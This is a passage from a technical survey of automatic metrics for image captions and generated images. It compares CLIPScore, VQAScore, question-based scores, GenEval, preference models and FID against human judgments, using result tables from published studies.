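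SPICE turns each caption into a list of objects, attributes and relations, then calculates F1 from the items that match. Two captions of one photo in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) can illustrate this. A person wrote "A large black cat laying on top of a pink piece of luggage", and several captioning programs produced "A black cat sitting on top of a red suitcase". If the human caption is the only reference, SPICE compares its six items with the machine caption's five. If SPICE does not treat "suitcase" and "luggage" as synonyms, only the cat and its colour match, so precision is 2/5, recall is 2/6 and F1 is 0.36. Yet Kasai and colleagues gave the machine caption full marks and took a point off the human one for calling the suitcase pink.

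### The first results

Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on three sets of ratings for single captions. Flickr8K-Expert contains expert grades, Flickr8K-CF contains 145,000 yes-or-no judgments by crowdworkers, and Composite combines captions from three photo collections. The table gives Kendall's tau, but the second column uses a different version of it, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

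| Metric | References | Flickr8K-Expert | Flickr8K-CF | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 4–5 | 0.308 | 0.169 | 0.306 |
| CIDEr | 4–5 | 0.439 | 0.246 | 0.377 |
| SPICE | 4–5 | 0.449 | 0.244 | 0.403 |
| CLIPScore | None | 0.512 | 0.344 | 0.538 |
| RefCLIPScore | 4–5 | 0.530 | 0.364 | 0.554 |

CLIPScore beat metrics that used four or five human captions, although its lead over the best earlier metric was small. ViLBERTScore-F, which uses both the image and the references, scored 0.501 on Flickr8K-Expert and 0.524 on Composite. Adding references to CLIPScore improved its results on all three sets by only about 0.02.

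References made more difference when the task was to catch a specific mistake. The FOIL dataset pairs each correct caption with a copy that has one object replaced by a plausible alternative, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The table shows how often each metric scored the correct caption higher, on pairs for 32,000 images.

| Metric | With one reference | With four references |
|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 75.5% | 86.1% |
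| CIDEr | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| BERTScore | 88.6% | 92.1% |
| RefCLIPScore | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| CLIPScore (no references) | 87.2% | 87.2% |

CLIPScore did better than CIDEr when CIDEr used one reference caption, but worse when CIDEr used four. When several people have called the object a motorcycle, their captions give a text metric good evidence that "bicycle" is wrong.

CLIP might have seen some of the test images during training, so Hessel and colleagues also collected 250 personal photos that had never been online. Two programs captioned each photo, and CLIPScore chose the caption that most raters preferred 86% of the time. But raters preferred the same program's captions 81% of the time, so a metric that always chose that program would have done nearly as well. The test suggests that CLIPScore works on new images, but it is weak evidence that CLIPScore can tell which of two captions is better.

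Hessel and colleagues also checked which metrics add information beyond what the others provide. CLIPScore was the most informative single metric on both Composite and Flickr8K-Expert, but SPICE still explained some of the remaining variation in the Flickr8K-Expert ratings. They recommended reporting at least one metric that uses the image and one that uses only references.

### Alt-text, news and engaging captions

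The captions in these tests describe ordinary photos literally. Hessel and colleagues also tried other kinds, starting with alt-text, the description that a screen reader speaks aloud for a blind user. Experts in alt-text had rated 2,800 descriptions of images on Twitter, including screenshots and memes. CLIPScore's tau with these ratings was 0.484, compared with 0.15 for the best reference-based metric and 0.25 for the length of the description alone. But the images had no reference descriptions, so the reference-based metrics used the text of the tweet, which often doesn't describe the image. The result is good evidence that CLIPScore works on varied web images, but it doesn't show that CLIPScore would beat reference-based metrics given properly written references.

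News captions gave the opposite result. Raters saw a photo from the *New York Times*, its published caption and captions from two programs, and were asked which program's caption was closer to the published one. METEOR, an overlap metric that also credits synonyms, matched their choices 93% of the time, while CLIPScore matched them only 65% of the time. The 93% probably overstates METEOR's reliability, because the raters were asked to judge nearly the same thing that METEOR measures.

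CLIPScore still made mistakes on these photos. It gave a higher score to "The dining room at Elle Decor" for a picture of a room, while raters preferred a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York. According to the published caption, the home was on a tour organised by that group, which nobody could have learned from the picture. CLIPScore did better when the photo contained the evidence, as with a famous face like Muhammad Ali's or a black-and-white print that had to be from 1933 rather than 1977.

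Reference-based and reference-free metrics both did poorly on captions meant to be engaging. Neither the photo nor a single reference caption shows which remark people will enjoy. People preferred a caption with personality to a plain description 65% of the time, but CLIPScore scored the plain one higher 80% of the time. When both captions had personality, CLIPScore agreed with people on 57% of pairs, the same as a rule based on length. CIDEr and SPICE, each with one reference, agreed on 53% and 51%.

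These results suggest that CLIPScore is useful when the image contains what a person would need to judge the caption. When the judgment depends on names, events or the purpose of the picture, a reference can supply that information, but evaluators have to ask people about matters of taste.

### Word order, counting and small details

CLIPScore can also miss things that are plainly visible. *BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) tested it on Winoground, where each example has two images and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order, as in "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A metric passes the text test if it picks the right caption for each image, the image test if it picks the right image for each caption, and the group test if it does both.

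CLIPScore has been compared with two metrics that process the image and caption together. VQAScore is the probability that a large model answers "Yes" when given the image and asked whether it shows what the text describes. BEiTScore is a much smaller model that Gomes and colleagues trained on captions with planted errors and then on human ratings.

| Scorer | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
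| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIPScore | 35.5% | 11.3% | 8.5% |
| BEiTScore, larger version | 55.5% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| VQAScore | 60.8% | 55.3% | 44.8% |
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

CLIPScore did worse than chance on the image and group tests, probably because CLIP gives the two captions nearly the same embedding. The same image then scores higher for both captions, which is always wrong for one of them, whereas random guesses are sometimes right for both.

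Another benchmark, SugarCrepe, separates different kinds of mistake. CLIPScore detected 93.6% of captions in which one object replaced another, but only 61.2% of those in which two objects had swapped places, where guessing would get 50%. On a third benchmark, VALSE, it scored 56% to 66% on counting, 60% on who did what to whom, and 61% on spatial relations. The VALSE figures may contain errors, because the average printed for CLIPScore does not match its individual results, but they agree with the other two benchmarks.

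CLIP also has trouble with small details. It shrinks a large photo to 224 × 224 pixels, so a distant sign or a bird's beak may disappear before CLIP compares the image with the caption. It then represents the whole image with 512 numbers, which limits how much of the remaining detail it can keep.

A metric can agree closely with human ratings and still have these weaknesses. In the same study, CLIPScore had a higher tau on Flickr8K-Expert than VQAScore (0.523 against 0.410), even though VQAScore passed the Winoground group test five times as often. Most captions in Flickr8K-Expert are right or wrong for simpler reasons than word order.

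Results for PAC-S support this reading. Sarto and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as an improved CLIPScore, fine-tuning CLIP on additional machine-made captions and images. In the comparison by Gomes and colleagues, PAC-S raised tau on Flickr8K-Expert from 0.523 to 0.543 but passed the Winoground group test only 6.8% of the time. More training on matched pairs evidently did not make CLIP sensitive to word order.

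### Social bias

CLIP also learned associations from the web that can affect its scores. Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, collected 92,049 photos of people with various jobs, activities and objects. For each photo they wrote one caption with the right gender and one with the wrong gender, such as "a woman who is reading" and "a man who is reading". They checked whether CLIPScore was higher for the right caption equally often in photos of men and women.

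CLIPScore's accuracy differed significantly between photos of men and women for 54.86% of the 179 concepts. It was more accurate for women in photos of makeup artists and necklaces, and for men in photos of miners and basketball. A correct caption of a makeup artist is therefore more likely to score lower than an incorrect one if the artist is a man.

BLEU, CIDEr and the other overlap metrics showed no such difference, and neither did the sum of CLIPScore and CIDEr. But the references in this test always stated the person's gender, which made errors by an overlap metric very unlikely. Real references often say only "a person" or describe something else in the picture, so they would do less to prevent such errors.

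Such a bias can hide differences between captioning systems. Qiu and colleagues compared a captioning model with a version they had made less gender-biased. Both had an average CLIPScore of 66.2, and the original model's caption scored higher for 53.7% of the images. When they trained the original model to maximise CLIPScore, the share of captions with the wrong gender rose from 6.3% to 6.8%.

### When people wrote the caption

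Reference-based metrics have a different weakness. They can underrate a caption that is better than the references or just more specific. Kasai and colleagues rated five captions for each of 500 COCO photos, one written by a person and four by captioning programs, for accuracy and coverage of the important content. The human captions averaged 4.56 out of 5, and the best program's averaged 4.25. CIDEr reversed that order, giving the human captions 111.5 and the program's 141.8. In one photo, water from a broken fire hydrant makes a rainbow. Only the human caption mentioned the rainbow, but its CIDEr score was 120.5, while a machine caption that described just the hydrant and the water scored 205.2.

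CLIPScore ranked the human captions first, but only by 0.791 to 0.784. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.28 for coverage and 0.17 for accuracy, so it reflected how much of the image a caption described better than whether the description was correct. RefCLIPScore's correlations were 0.26 for coverage and 0.31 for accuracy. The references evidently helped it detect errors, as they had on FOIL.

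The programs in that study are now old, and people no longer lead by as much. In *VCRScore* (Ruiz, Ramírez and Moctezuma, 2024), four raters scored captions for 100 COCO photos. Human captions earned 88.7% of the possible points and the best model's earned 86.5%. One rater agreed poorly with their own scores from three months earlier, so this small gap is weak evidence that the human captions were better.

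A year later, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, found that long image descriptions by leading models such as GPT-4o matched or surpassed those written by people. A human caption is therefore no longer a safe upper limit on quality.

### Long captions

Current models often write a paragraph about an image, while COCO captions average about ten words. CLIP reads at most 77 tokens, roughly 50 or 60 English words, and the standard program cuts off the rest. Gomes and colleagues planted errors after the 77th token of long captions and tested whether each metric scored the correct version higher. CLIPScore's accuracy was 0% because the two versions were identical up to the cut, so their scores always tied, and the test counted ties as failures. A version of CLIP that accepts longer texts reached 67%, and the larger BEiTScore reached 91%.

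Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results avoids truncation, but a thorough caption can then get a lower score than a brief one, because a sentence about a minor detail matches the whole image less well than a sentence about the main subject. In *VELA*, Matsuda, Wada and colleagues (2025) tested sentence averaging on captions with a mean length of over 100 words, using human ratings of how fully each caption described its image. CLIPScore's tau with these ratings fell from 0.245 to −0.086 on one test set and from 0.273 to 0.128 on the other.

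Cheng and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their annotators made more than 6,000 comparisons between two detailed captions of the same image, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. The captions came from 14 models and from people. The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with the annotators on individual pairs, and the Spearman correlation between its ranking of the models and theirs.

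| Evaluator | Uses a reference | Agreement on pairs | Ranking of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | No | 68.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | No | 62.8% | 0.930 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 62.7% | 0.943 |
| Caption length | No | 58.5% | 0.710 |
| METEOR | Yes | 57.6% | 0.785 |
| SPICE | Yes | 41.7% | 0.275 |
| CIDEr | Yes | 38.4% | −0.279 |
| CLIPScore | No | 32.5% | −0.574 |

CLIPScore's ranking of the models was closer to the reverse of the human ranking than to the human ranking itself. Its Kendall's tau was −0.451, which means it put 66 of the 91 pairs of models in the wrong order. The errors were systematic, since CLIPScore did worst where the choice was easiest. It agreed with annotators on only 26.6% of pairs when one model was far better than the other, compared with 35.5% when the models were closest. It seems to have consistently given higher scores to the captions of weaker models, perhaps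 because those captions were shorter. This makes it unsuitable for ranking models on detailed captions.

CIDEr did poorly even with references, because two people who describe a scene at length will choose different details and words. METEOR did much better, but barely beat the simple rule of preferring the longer caption.

### Judges and references on detailed captions

GPT-4o's ranking of the models was close to the human ranking with or without a reference. Adding the reference corrected the order of two of the 91 pairs of models but did not change agreement on individual comparisons. On the closest comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with the annotators 56% of the time either way, while a second annotator agreed 62% of the time.

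Matsuda and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o a reference could make its caption scores worse. Their raters scored long captions for descriptiveness (how much of the image a caption covers) and relevance (whether its details are right). The table gives Kendall's tau on the two test sets. They trained one of the metrics, VELA, on ratings from the same collection, which gives it an advantage over the others.

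| Evaluator | Uses references | Descriptiveness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | No | 0.245 / 0.273 | 0.186 / 0.225 |
| RefCLIPScore | Yes | 0.134 / 0.212 | 0.073 / 0.103 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.541 / 0.436 | 0.368 / 0.373 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.470 / 0.469 | 0.262 / 0.304 |
| VELA | Yes | 0.564 / 0.540 | 0.400 / 0.523 |
| People | No | 0.561 / 0.489 | 0.466 / 0.526 |

GPT-4o agreed less with people about relevance on both test sets when it was given references. It may have treated correct details as errors when the references left them out. The judge that Kumar and colleagues tested on news summaries probably did the same. For descriptiveness, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell on one test set and rose on the other when it was given references.

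The case for references is stronger when a description has a purpose that the image does not reveal. In *PoSh*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) studied descriptions of artworks for blind and low-vision readers. Their references came from the US National Gallery of Art, whose guidelines cover matters such as how to describe colour and handle ambiguous pictures. Art history students compared pairs of machine-written descriptions.

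The PoSh metric breaks the reference and the candidate into objects, attributes and relations. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how clearly each item appears in the other text. Items in the candidate that are missing from the reference count as mistakes, and items in the reference that are missing from the candidate count as omissions. PoSh doesn't use the image, so a true detail that the gallery's writer left out also counts as a mistake.

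PoSh agreed with the students' overall choices 70.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for GPT-5, which used the reference but not the image, and 67.3% for GPT-4o, which used both. PoSh's lead was clearest on omissions, while GPT-5 and two other evaluators agreed with the students slightly more often about mistakes. The students had read the reference before judging, and their instructions defined an omission as a detail of the reference that the candidate lacked. Both favour PoSh, much as the instructions for news captions favoured METEOR. But the reference may be the right standard for a gallery that wants descriptions like its own.

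On CapArena's everyday photos, PoSh agreed with annotators on 59.2% of pairs, barely more than caption length did (58.7%). On the artworks, length agreed with the students only 38.0% of the time, so an evaluator who trusted length because of its results on the photos would have been badly misled.

A judge's agreement with annotators also depends on whether it sees the captions together or separately. On CapArena, GPT-4o with references agreed with annotators on 62.7% of pairs when Cheng and colleagues showed it both captions together, but on 55.4% when Ananthram and colleagues had it score each caption separately. The prompts also differed, but Cheng and colleagues had found the same pattern in people, who graded single captions inconsistently and were more consistent when comparing two.

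GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer judges may detect details that it missed. Judges may still favour captions from their own model. Because of this concern, Hirano, Wada and colleagues (2025) developed a metric that does not use a large language model, described in *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings*. They trained it on about 333,000 human judgments, and it works with or without references. In CapArena, GPT-4o's estimates of how often each model won were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for METEOR, so any such bias did not stop it from ranking the models well.

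Speed is the other reason to consider a smaller metric. In tests by Matsuda and colleagues, CLIPScore took 26 milliseconds per caption, VELA took 260 and GPT-4o took about 1,900. BEiTScore is also far faster than a large judge, and its larger version reached a tau of 0.602 on Flickr8K-Expert, compared with 0.523 for CLIPScore. For scoring millions of captions, a trained metric of this size is now a better default than CLIPScore, although it still fails the Winoground group test about two times in three.

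## Scoring generated images

In image generation, the source is a written prompt and the candidate is a picture, the reverse of captioning. An evaluator may want to know whether the picture matches the prompt, whether people would like it, or whether a generator's pictures as a set resemble real ones. A generator can do well on one of these and badly on another. A beautiful picture may leave out half of what its prompt describes, and a generator that draws the same perfect cat every time matches the prompt "a cat" but lacks the variety of real cat photographs. Readers therefore need to know which property a reported score measures before relying on it.

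| What the evaluator wants to know | Basis of comparison | Common scores |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image match its prompt? | The prompt | CLIPScore, TIFA, Davidsonian Scene Graph, VQAScore |
| Would people like it? | Choices that people made between other images | ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 |
| Do the images as a set look real? | A set of real images | Fréchet Inception Distance, CMMD |
| Does it reproduce a particular picture? | That picture | PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS |

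### CLIPScore on prompts

To measure how well an image matches its prompt, the evaluator gives CLIPScore the prompt in place of a caption. The calculation and its weaknesses stay the same.

Suppose the prompt is "a red cube on a blue sphere" and the generator draws a blue cube on a red sphere. The prompt and the image both contain a cube, a sphere, something red and something blue. Their embeddings barely encode which colour belongs to which shape, just as they barely encode word order in captions, so the swap lowers the score only slightly. With invented but typical cosines of 0.31 for a correct image, 0.30 for the swapped one and 0.24 for an image without the sphere, the CLIPScores would be 0.775, 0.75 and 0.60. Omitting the sphere lowers the score seven times as much as swapping the colours.

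Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, broke down results on Winoground, a benchmark of paired images and captions, by the skill each example requires. On examples that depend on attributes such as colour, CLIPScore passed the group test 13.0% of the time, below the 16.7% expected from random guessing.

CLIPScore does better when the images differ in more obvious ways. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) compared CLIP similarity with people's ratings of how well generated pictures followed their prompts, and found a correlation of around 0.4 for every version of CLIP it tested.

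### Asking questions about the image

Other methods check the parts of a prompt separately. TIFA has a language model write questions about the prompt and their expected answers. A vision model then answers the questions from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match. For the cube and sphere, one question might be "What colour is the cube?", with red, blue, green and yellow as the options.

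Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) uses only yes-or-no questions that don't overlap and arranges them so that some depend on others. A question counts as satisfied only if the answer is yes both to it and to every question it depends on.

| Question | Depends on | Correct image | Colours swapped | Sphere missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cube? | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Is there a sphere? | – | Yes | Yes | No |
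| 3. Is the cube red? | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4. Is the sphere blue? | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 5. Is the cube on the sphere? | 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score | | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The dependencies matter in the last column. If the background is blue, a vision model might answer yes to question 4 even though there is no sphere, and DSG would disregard that answer.

Swapping the colours now lowers the score by 0.4 instead of 0.025, and the two failed questions show what is wrong with the image. But the method relies on good questions. For the prompt "someone talks on the phone angrily while another person sits happily", Lin and colleagues found that DSG generated the question "is the someone talking angrily?", which could refer to either person.

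They proposed VQAScore, which replaces the list with a single question about the whole prompt:

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show 'a red cube on a blue sphere'? Please answer yes or no.")

The probability a model assigns to "yes" carries more information than a plain yes or no. LLaVA-1.5, one of the vision models tested, answered yes to 80% of the DSG questions on Winoground for which the correct answer was no. If its probability of yes is 0.95 for a correct image and 0.60 for a wrong one, its plain answer is yes for both, but the probabilities still rank the correct image higher.

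Lin and colleagues reported that VQAScore passed Winoground's group test 46.0% of the time, compared with 16.0% for TIFA and 9.8% for DSG, when all three used the same vision model. TIFA and DSG did no better than guessing. However, Winoground's sentences are unusually hard to split into questions, so the result is weaker evidence of how the methods compare on a prompt as simple as the cube and sphere.

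### Agreement with people on GenAI-Bench

*GenAI-Bench* (2024) tested the scores on 1,600 prompts from professional designers. Six generators from 2022 and 2023, including Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3, produced the images. Three annotators rated how well each image matched its prompt, from 1 ("does not match at all") to 5 ("matches exactly"), and agreed fairly well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72.

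| Score | Pairwise accuracy | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 49.6% | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| CLIPScore | 50.8% | 0.164 | 0.118 |
| DSG | 54.6% | 0.293 | 0.224 |
| ImageReward | 56.6% | 0.350 | 0.240 |
| PickScore | 57.1% | 0.354 | 0.250 |
| VQAScore | 64.1% | 0.499 | 0.398 |

The accuracy figures use tie calibration, so 50% is not the result to expect from guessing. The correlations make the weakness of CLIPScore clearer.

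VQAScore's lead is large, but the same research group developed both the score and the benchmark. The comparison also includes pairs of images made from different prompts, so a score could do better by tracking prompt difficulty, even if it measures image quality poorly, as with the source-only sentinel in translation. To address this, the group ran a second test, using each score to pick the best of several images made from one prompt. Picking from three to nine images by VQAScore raised the average human rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points, while picking by CLIPScore left it unchanged or lowered it.

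### The challenge from T2IScoreScore

Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, doubted that ratings like these were a fair test. They noted that developers usually validated a new score on their own data, and that style and image quality may influence how raters judge the match between image and prompt. Their benchmark, T2IScoreScore, counts errors instead, using 165 prompts with 4 to 76 images each. For "a Christmas tree with lights and a teddy bear", one group of images might be correct, a second lack the bear, and a third lack both the bear and the lights.

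A good score should fall as errors accumulate. The benchmark compares images only within a series where errors are added step by step, so it doesn't depend on whether a missing bear is worse than missing lights. For the same reason, DSG's higher score for the swapped colours (0.6) than for the missing sphere (0.4) is little evidence that swapping the colours is the smaller error.

The table reports ordering and separation. Ordering is the average Spearman correlation between scores and error counts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Separation measures how far apart the scores of neighbouring groups lie, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap.

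| Score | Ordering, all images | Ordering, natural generator errors | Separation, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.714 | 0.693 | 0.907 |
| TIFA with GPT-4V | 0.779 | 0.695 | 0.832 |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 0.796 | 0.730 | 0.842 |
| DSG with mPLUG, a small vision model | 0.704 | 0.584 | 0.784 |

Saxon and colleagues concluded that scores that need little computation, such as CLIPScore, were sufficient or even preferable for detecting objective errors. DSG with GPT-4V needed roughly a million times as much computation for an ordering score only 0.08 higher.

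The ordering results support part of this conclusion, especially since the Spearman calculation slightly penalises scores that never tie. The separation results are less convincing because many groups hold only a few images and the statistic ignores which group scored higher. If two groups hold one image each, any difference between their scores counts as perfect separation, even if the worse image scored higher. With three images in each group, the statistic would average about 0.57 for random scores without ties. CLIPScore almost never produces ties, while TIFA and DSG often do, so part of CLIPScore's lead probably comes from the statistic.

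The disagreement with *GenAI-Bench* is also smaller than it looks. CLIP usually detects a missing teddy bear, much as it detected replaced objects in captions, but it handles counting, comparison and negation badly, and the designers' prompts include all three. Saxon and colleagues also did not test VQAScore. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because generators and vision models have greatly improved since, but they still show that the vision model behind a question-based score matters as much as the questions.

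### How GenEval drifted from human judgment

GenEval, released in 2023, became a standard benchmark for how well images match their prompts. It has 553 short prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions. A detector finds the objects in each image, CLIP identifies their colours, and a program works out their positions from the boxes around them. At release, GenEval's results agreed with human judgments on 83% of images.

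*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether this was still true. The study collected 23,226 human judgments of images from eight generators, with three judgments per image. The table shows the percentage of images that GenEval and people each judged correct.

| Generator | GenEval | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 |
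| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025) | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |

People ranked Gemini first, but GenEval scored it below Qwen-Image and Bagel. GenEval's error varies too much between generators to correct by adding a constant, and it is much larger than the 2- or 3-point gains that papers often report.

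Kamath and colleagues call this *benchmark drift*. The prompts and the scoring program stayed the same while the images changed. GenEval's detector was trained on COCO photographs, where dining tables are usually seen from above and surrounded by chairs or people. It recognised Stable Diffusion 2.1's table but labelled Bagel's a bench. The position rule is also likely to reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, because the two objects' bounding boxes overlap so much.

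Drift also hid that the benchmark had become too easy. Many current systems expand a prompt into a detailed description before generating an image. When Kamath and colleagues gave the generators prompts already expanded in this way, people judged 96.7% of Gemini's images correct, which left almost no room for improvement.

Later work found the same problem. *EPIC* (2026), which describes a way of controlling image generators, had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 images that GenEval had failed, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. The audit did not cover images that GenEval had passed, so it doesn't show how often GenEval accepts incorrect images. GPT-5.5 may also have been too lenient, but the result agrees in direction with the human study. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) still reports results on GenEval and DPG-Bench, another prompt-matching benchmark, but labels both "for reference only" because of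 the gap between their results and human preference.

### GenEval 2 and current vision judges

GenEval 2 replaces the detector with a vision-language model and the short prompts with harder ones. Each of its 800 prompts contains 3 to 10 "atoms", meaning objects, attributes, counts or relations. "A red cube on a blue sphere" would have five. One of the ten-atom prompts is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants".

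The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks one question per atom and keeps the probability of the right answer. Templates write both the prompts and the questions, so no atom goes unchecked. An ordinary average of the probabilities estimates how many atoms are right. A geometric mean, which multiplies the N probabilities and takes the Nth root, estimates whether the whole image is right:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

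For the image with swapped colours, suppose the probabilities are 0.98 for the cube, 0.97 for the sphere, 0.95 for the position, and 0.10 and 0.08 for the two colours. Their ordinary average is 0.62 and their geometric mean is 0.37. The geometric mean is lower because each low value shrinks the product.

Kamath and colleagues tested the methods with the vision model Qwen3-VL, using AUROC, here the probability that a correct image scores higher than an incorrect one. Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean reached 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. Lin and colleagues had found that question lists performed far worse than a single question, but their lists came from language models that sometimes wrote nonsense. Splitting a prompt into questions seems to work well when the questions are sound. An evaluator with free-form prompts has no templates, so they would have to check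 the questions first.

Soft-TIFA is better for ranking generators than for estimating how often they succeed. Its geometric mean put 26 of the 28 pairs of generators in the same order as people did. But the score can be higher than the success rate because an image with one wrong atom still earns partial credit. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6, while people judged only 31.0% of its images fully correct.

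Newer judges can drift too. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with vision models from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each agreed well with people about images from generators released before it and less well about later ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people declined less, perhaps because a question about one object is easier to answer when the picture as a whole looks unfamiliar. Kamath and colleagues warn that Soft-TIFA may still drift over a longer period, and they advise against closed judges such as GPT-4o because results can't be reproduced if the provider changes or withdraws the model.

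Other recent tests suggest that vision judges are more reliable for comparing generators than for checking single images, just as language-model judges are in translation. *UniGenBench++* (2025) compared judges with the human consensus on 1,200 individual requirements. Gemini disagreed with the consensus on 168 of them. The benchmark's offline evaluator had an accuracy of 83% and a kappa of 0.57, compared with 94.8% and 0.78 for a typical human annotator. Yet comparisons of generators stayed consistent across judges from different model families.

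That consistency is not guaranteed. *TIIF-Bench* (2025) reports that, on an older benchmark, GPT-4o rated the generator Midjourney v7 highly while specialised vision models rated it much lower. Adding a second judge from another model family is an easy precaution. For example, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) gives separate results from Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 on the OneIG-Bench benchmark.

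The same paper measured how much benchmark scores vary because a generator produces a different image each time. With one image per prompt, the standard deviation was about 1.3 points for one generator and 2.4 for another. Averaging four images per prompt reduced these to 0.6 and 1.2. With one image per prompt, the difference between two versions of the noisier generator would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so a 3-point gain could easily be luck.

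### Learned preference scores

None of these methods measures whether an image looks good. A cube with smeared edges can still match a prompt that asks for a cube. Kamath and colleagues asked their annotators about prompt match and image quality separately, so that poor quality would not lower an image's score for prompt match.

Learned preference scores predict which image people would choose. ImageReward starts from BLIP, a model of images and text, while PickScore and the HPS series start from CLIP. Their developers then trained these models further on large numbers of human judgments about generated images. In the usual set-up, people see two images made from one prompt and pick the better one. If the model gives the images scores a and b, the predicted probability that people pick the first is:

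p = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If the model scores the first image 1.2 and the second 0.2, the predicted probability that people will pick the first is 0.73. Training raises the predicted probability of whichever image people actually picked. The trained model needs only a prompt and an image, so it is reference-free, although past human choices determine which images it scores highly.

Those choices reflect several qualities. A rater may choose an image because it follows the prompt, because its colours are attractive, or because the other image has a deformed hand. This mixture explains why PickScore and ImageReward beat CLIPScore on *GenAI-Bench*, where raters judged only how well the image matched the prompt, and why a preference score is a poor check on details. The models had not learned from human feedback which attribute belongs to which object. On Winoground's group test, PickScore passed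 6.8% of examples and HPSv2 4.0%, compared with 7.8% for the untuned CLIPScore.

Scores trained on human preferences are not always the best at predicting them either. Lin and colleagues compared scores on 100 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of web users' choices between generated images. VQAScore matched the user's choice on 84 pairs, CLIPScore on 76 and PickScore on 70. The sample is too small to show whether CLIPScore is better than PickScore. The researchers had also removed pairs with doubtful labels, which may have left mostly pairs in which one image clearly matched the prompt better.

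Taste also varies between people and over time. A designer who wants a plain product photograph and a web user who wants a dramatic poster would choose different images, but a single score can only predict an average of the raters in its training data. Most of those raters compared images from generators that are several years old. Before using such a score to choose between current generators, a team should check it against the choices of the people it is making images for. Developers also train generators directly on preference scores, which makes a high score less informative.

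### Fréchet Inception Distance

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. It is reference-based, but it doesn't pair each generated image with its own reference, so shuffling either set or matching every image to the wrong prompt would not change the score.

The program first passes each image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort about a million photographs into 1,000 categories, and records 2,048 numbers from its last layer but one. It then summarises each set by the mean of these numbers (μ) and their covariance (Σ), which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. With r for the real set and g for the generated set:

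FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. With only one number per image, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, FID is (5 − 6)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. The second term here penalises the generator for too little variety. A lower FID is better, and two identical sets score 0.

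FID therefore combines realism and variety in one number. *CADMA* (2026) notes that a better FID does not show which of the two improved. Because FID squares the difference in variety, it also does not show whether the generated images vary too much or too little.

FID also depends on the number of images. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) compared sets of real images from CIFAR-10 with each other. The FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. The score is higher for small samples because they give a poor estimate of the large covariance matrix used in FID. Two FIDs are comparable only if they were computed with the same number of images and the same reference set. According to a summary in *TRIG* (2026), earlier studies showed that the method of resizing or compressing the images also changes the result.

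### Where FID departs from human judgment

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared FID with human judgment on 41 generators. More than 1,000 paid participants judged whether individual images were real or generated, giving 207,000 responses. The researchers scored each generator's realism by how often participants mistook its images for real ones.

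FID did not correlate strongly with this measure on any dataset except CIFAR-10, which consists of tiny pictures. People usually found images from diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in steps, the most realistic, but FID often ranked these models behind GANs, an older type of generator.

Stein and colleagues found that variety did not explain the gap between FID and human judgements. People judged only realism, so FID could have been right to give diffusion models worse scores if their images had been less varied. But GigaGAN, for example, was further from the variety of the real images than most diffusion models were, yet had a better FID. The more likely cause is the Inception network, which had learned to recognise categories of object. On photographs of faces, the features that most affected FID were therefore typically not part of the face.

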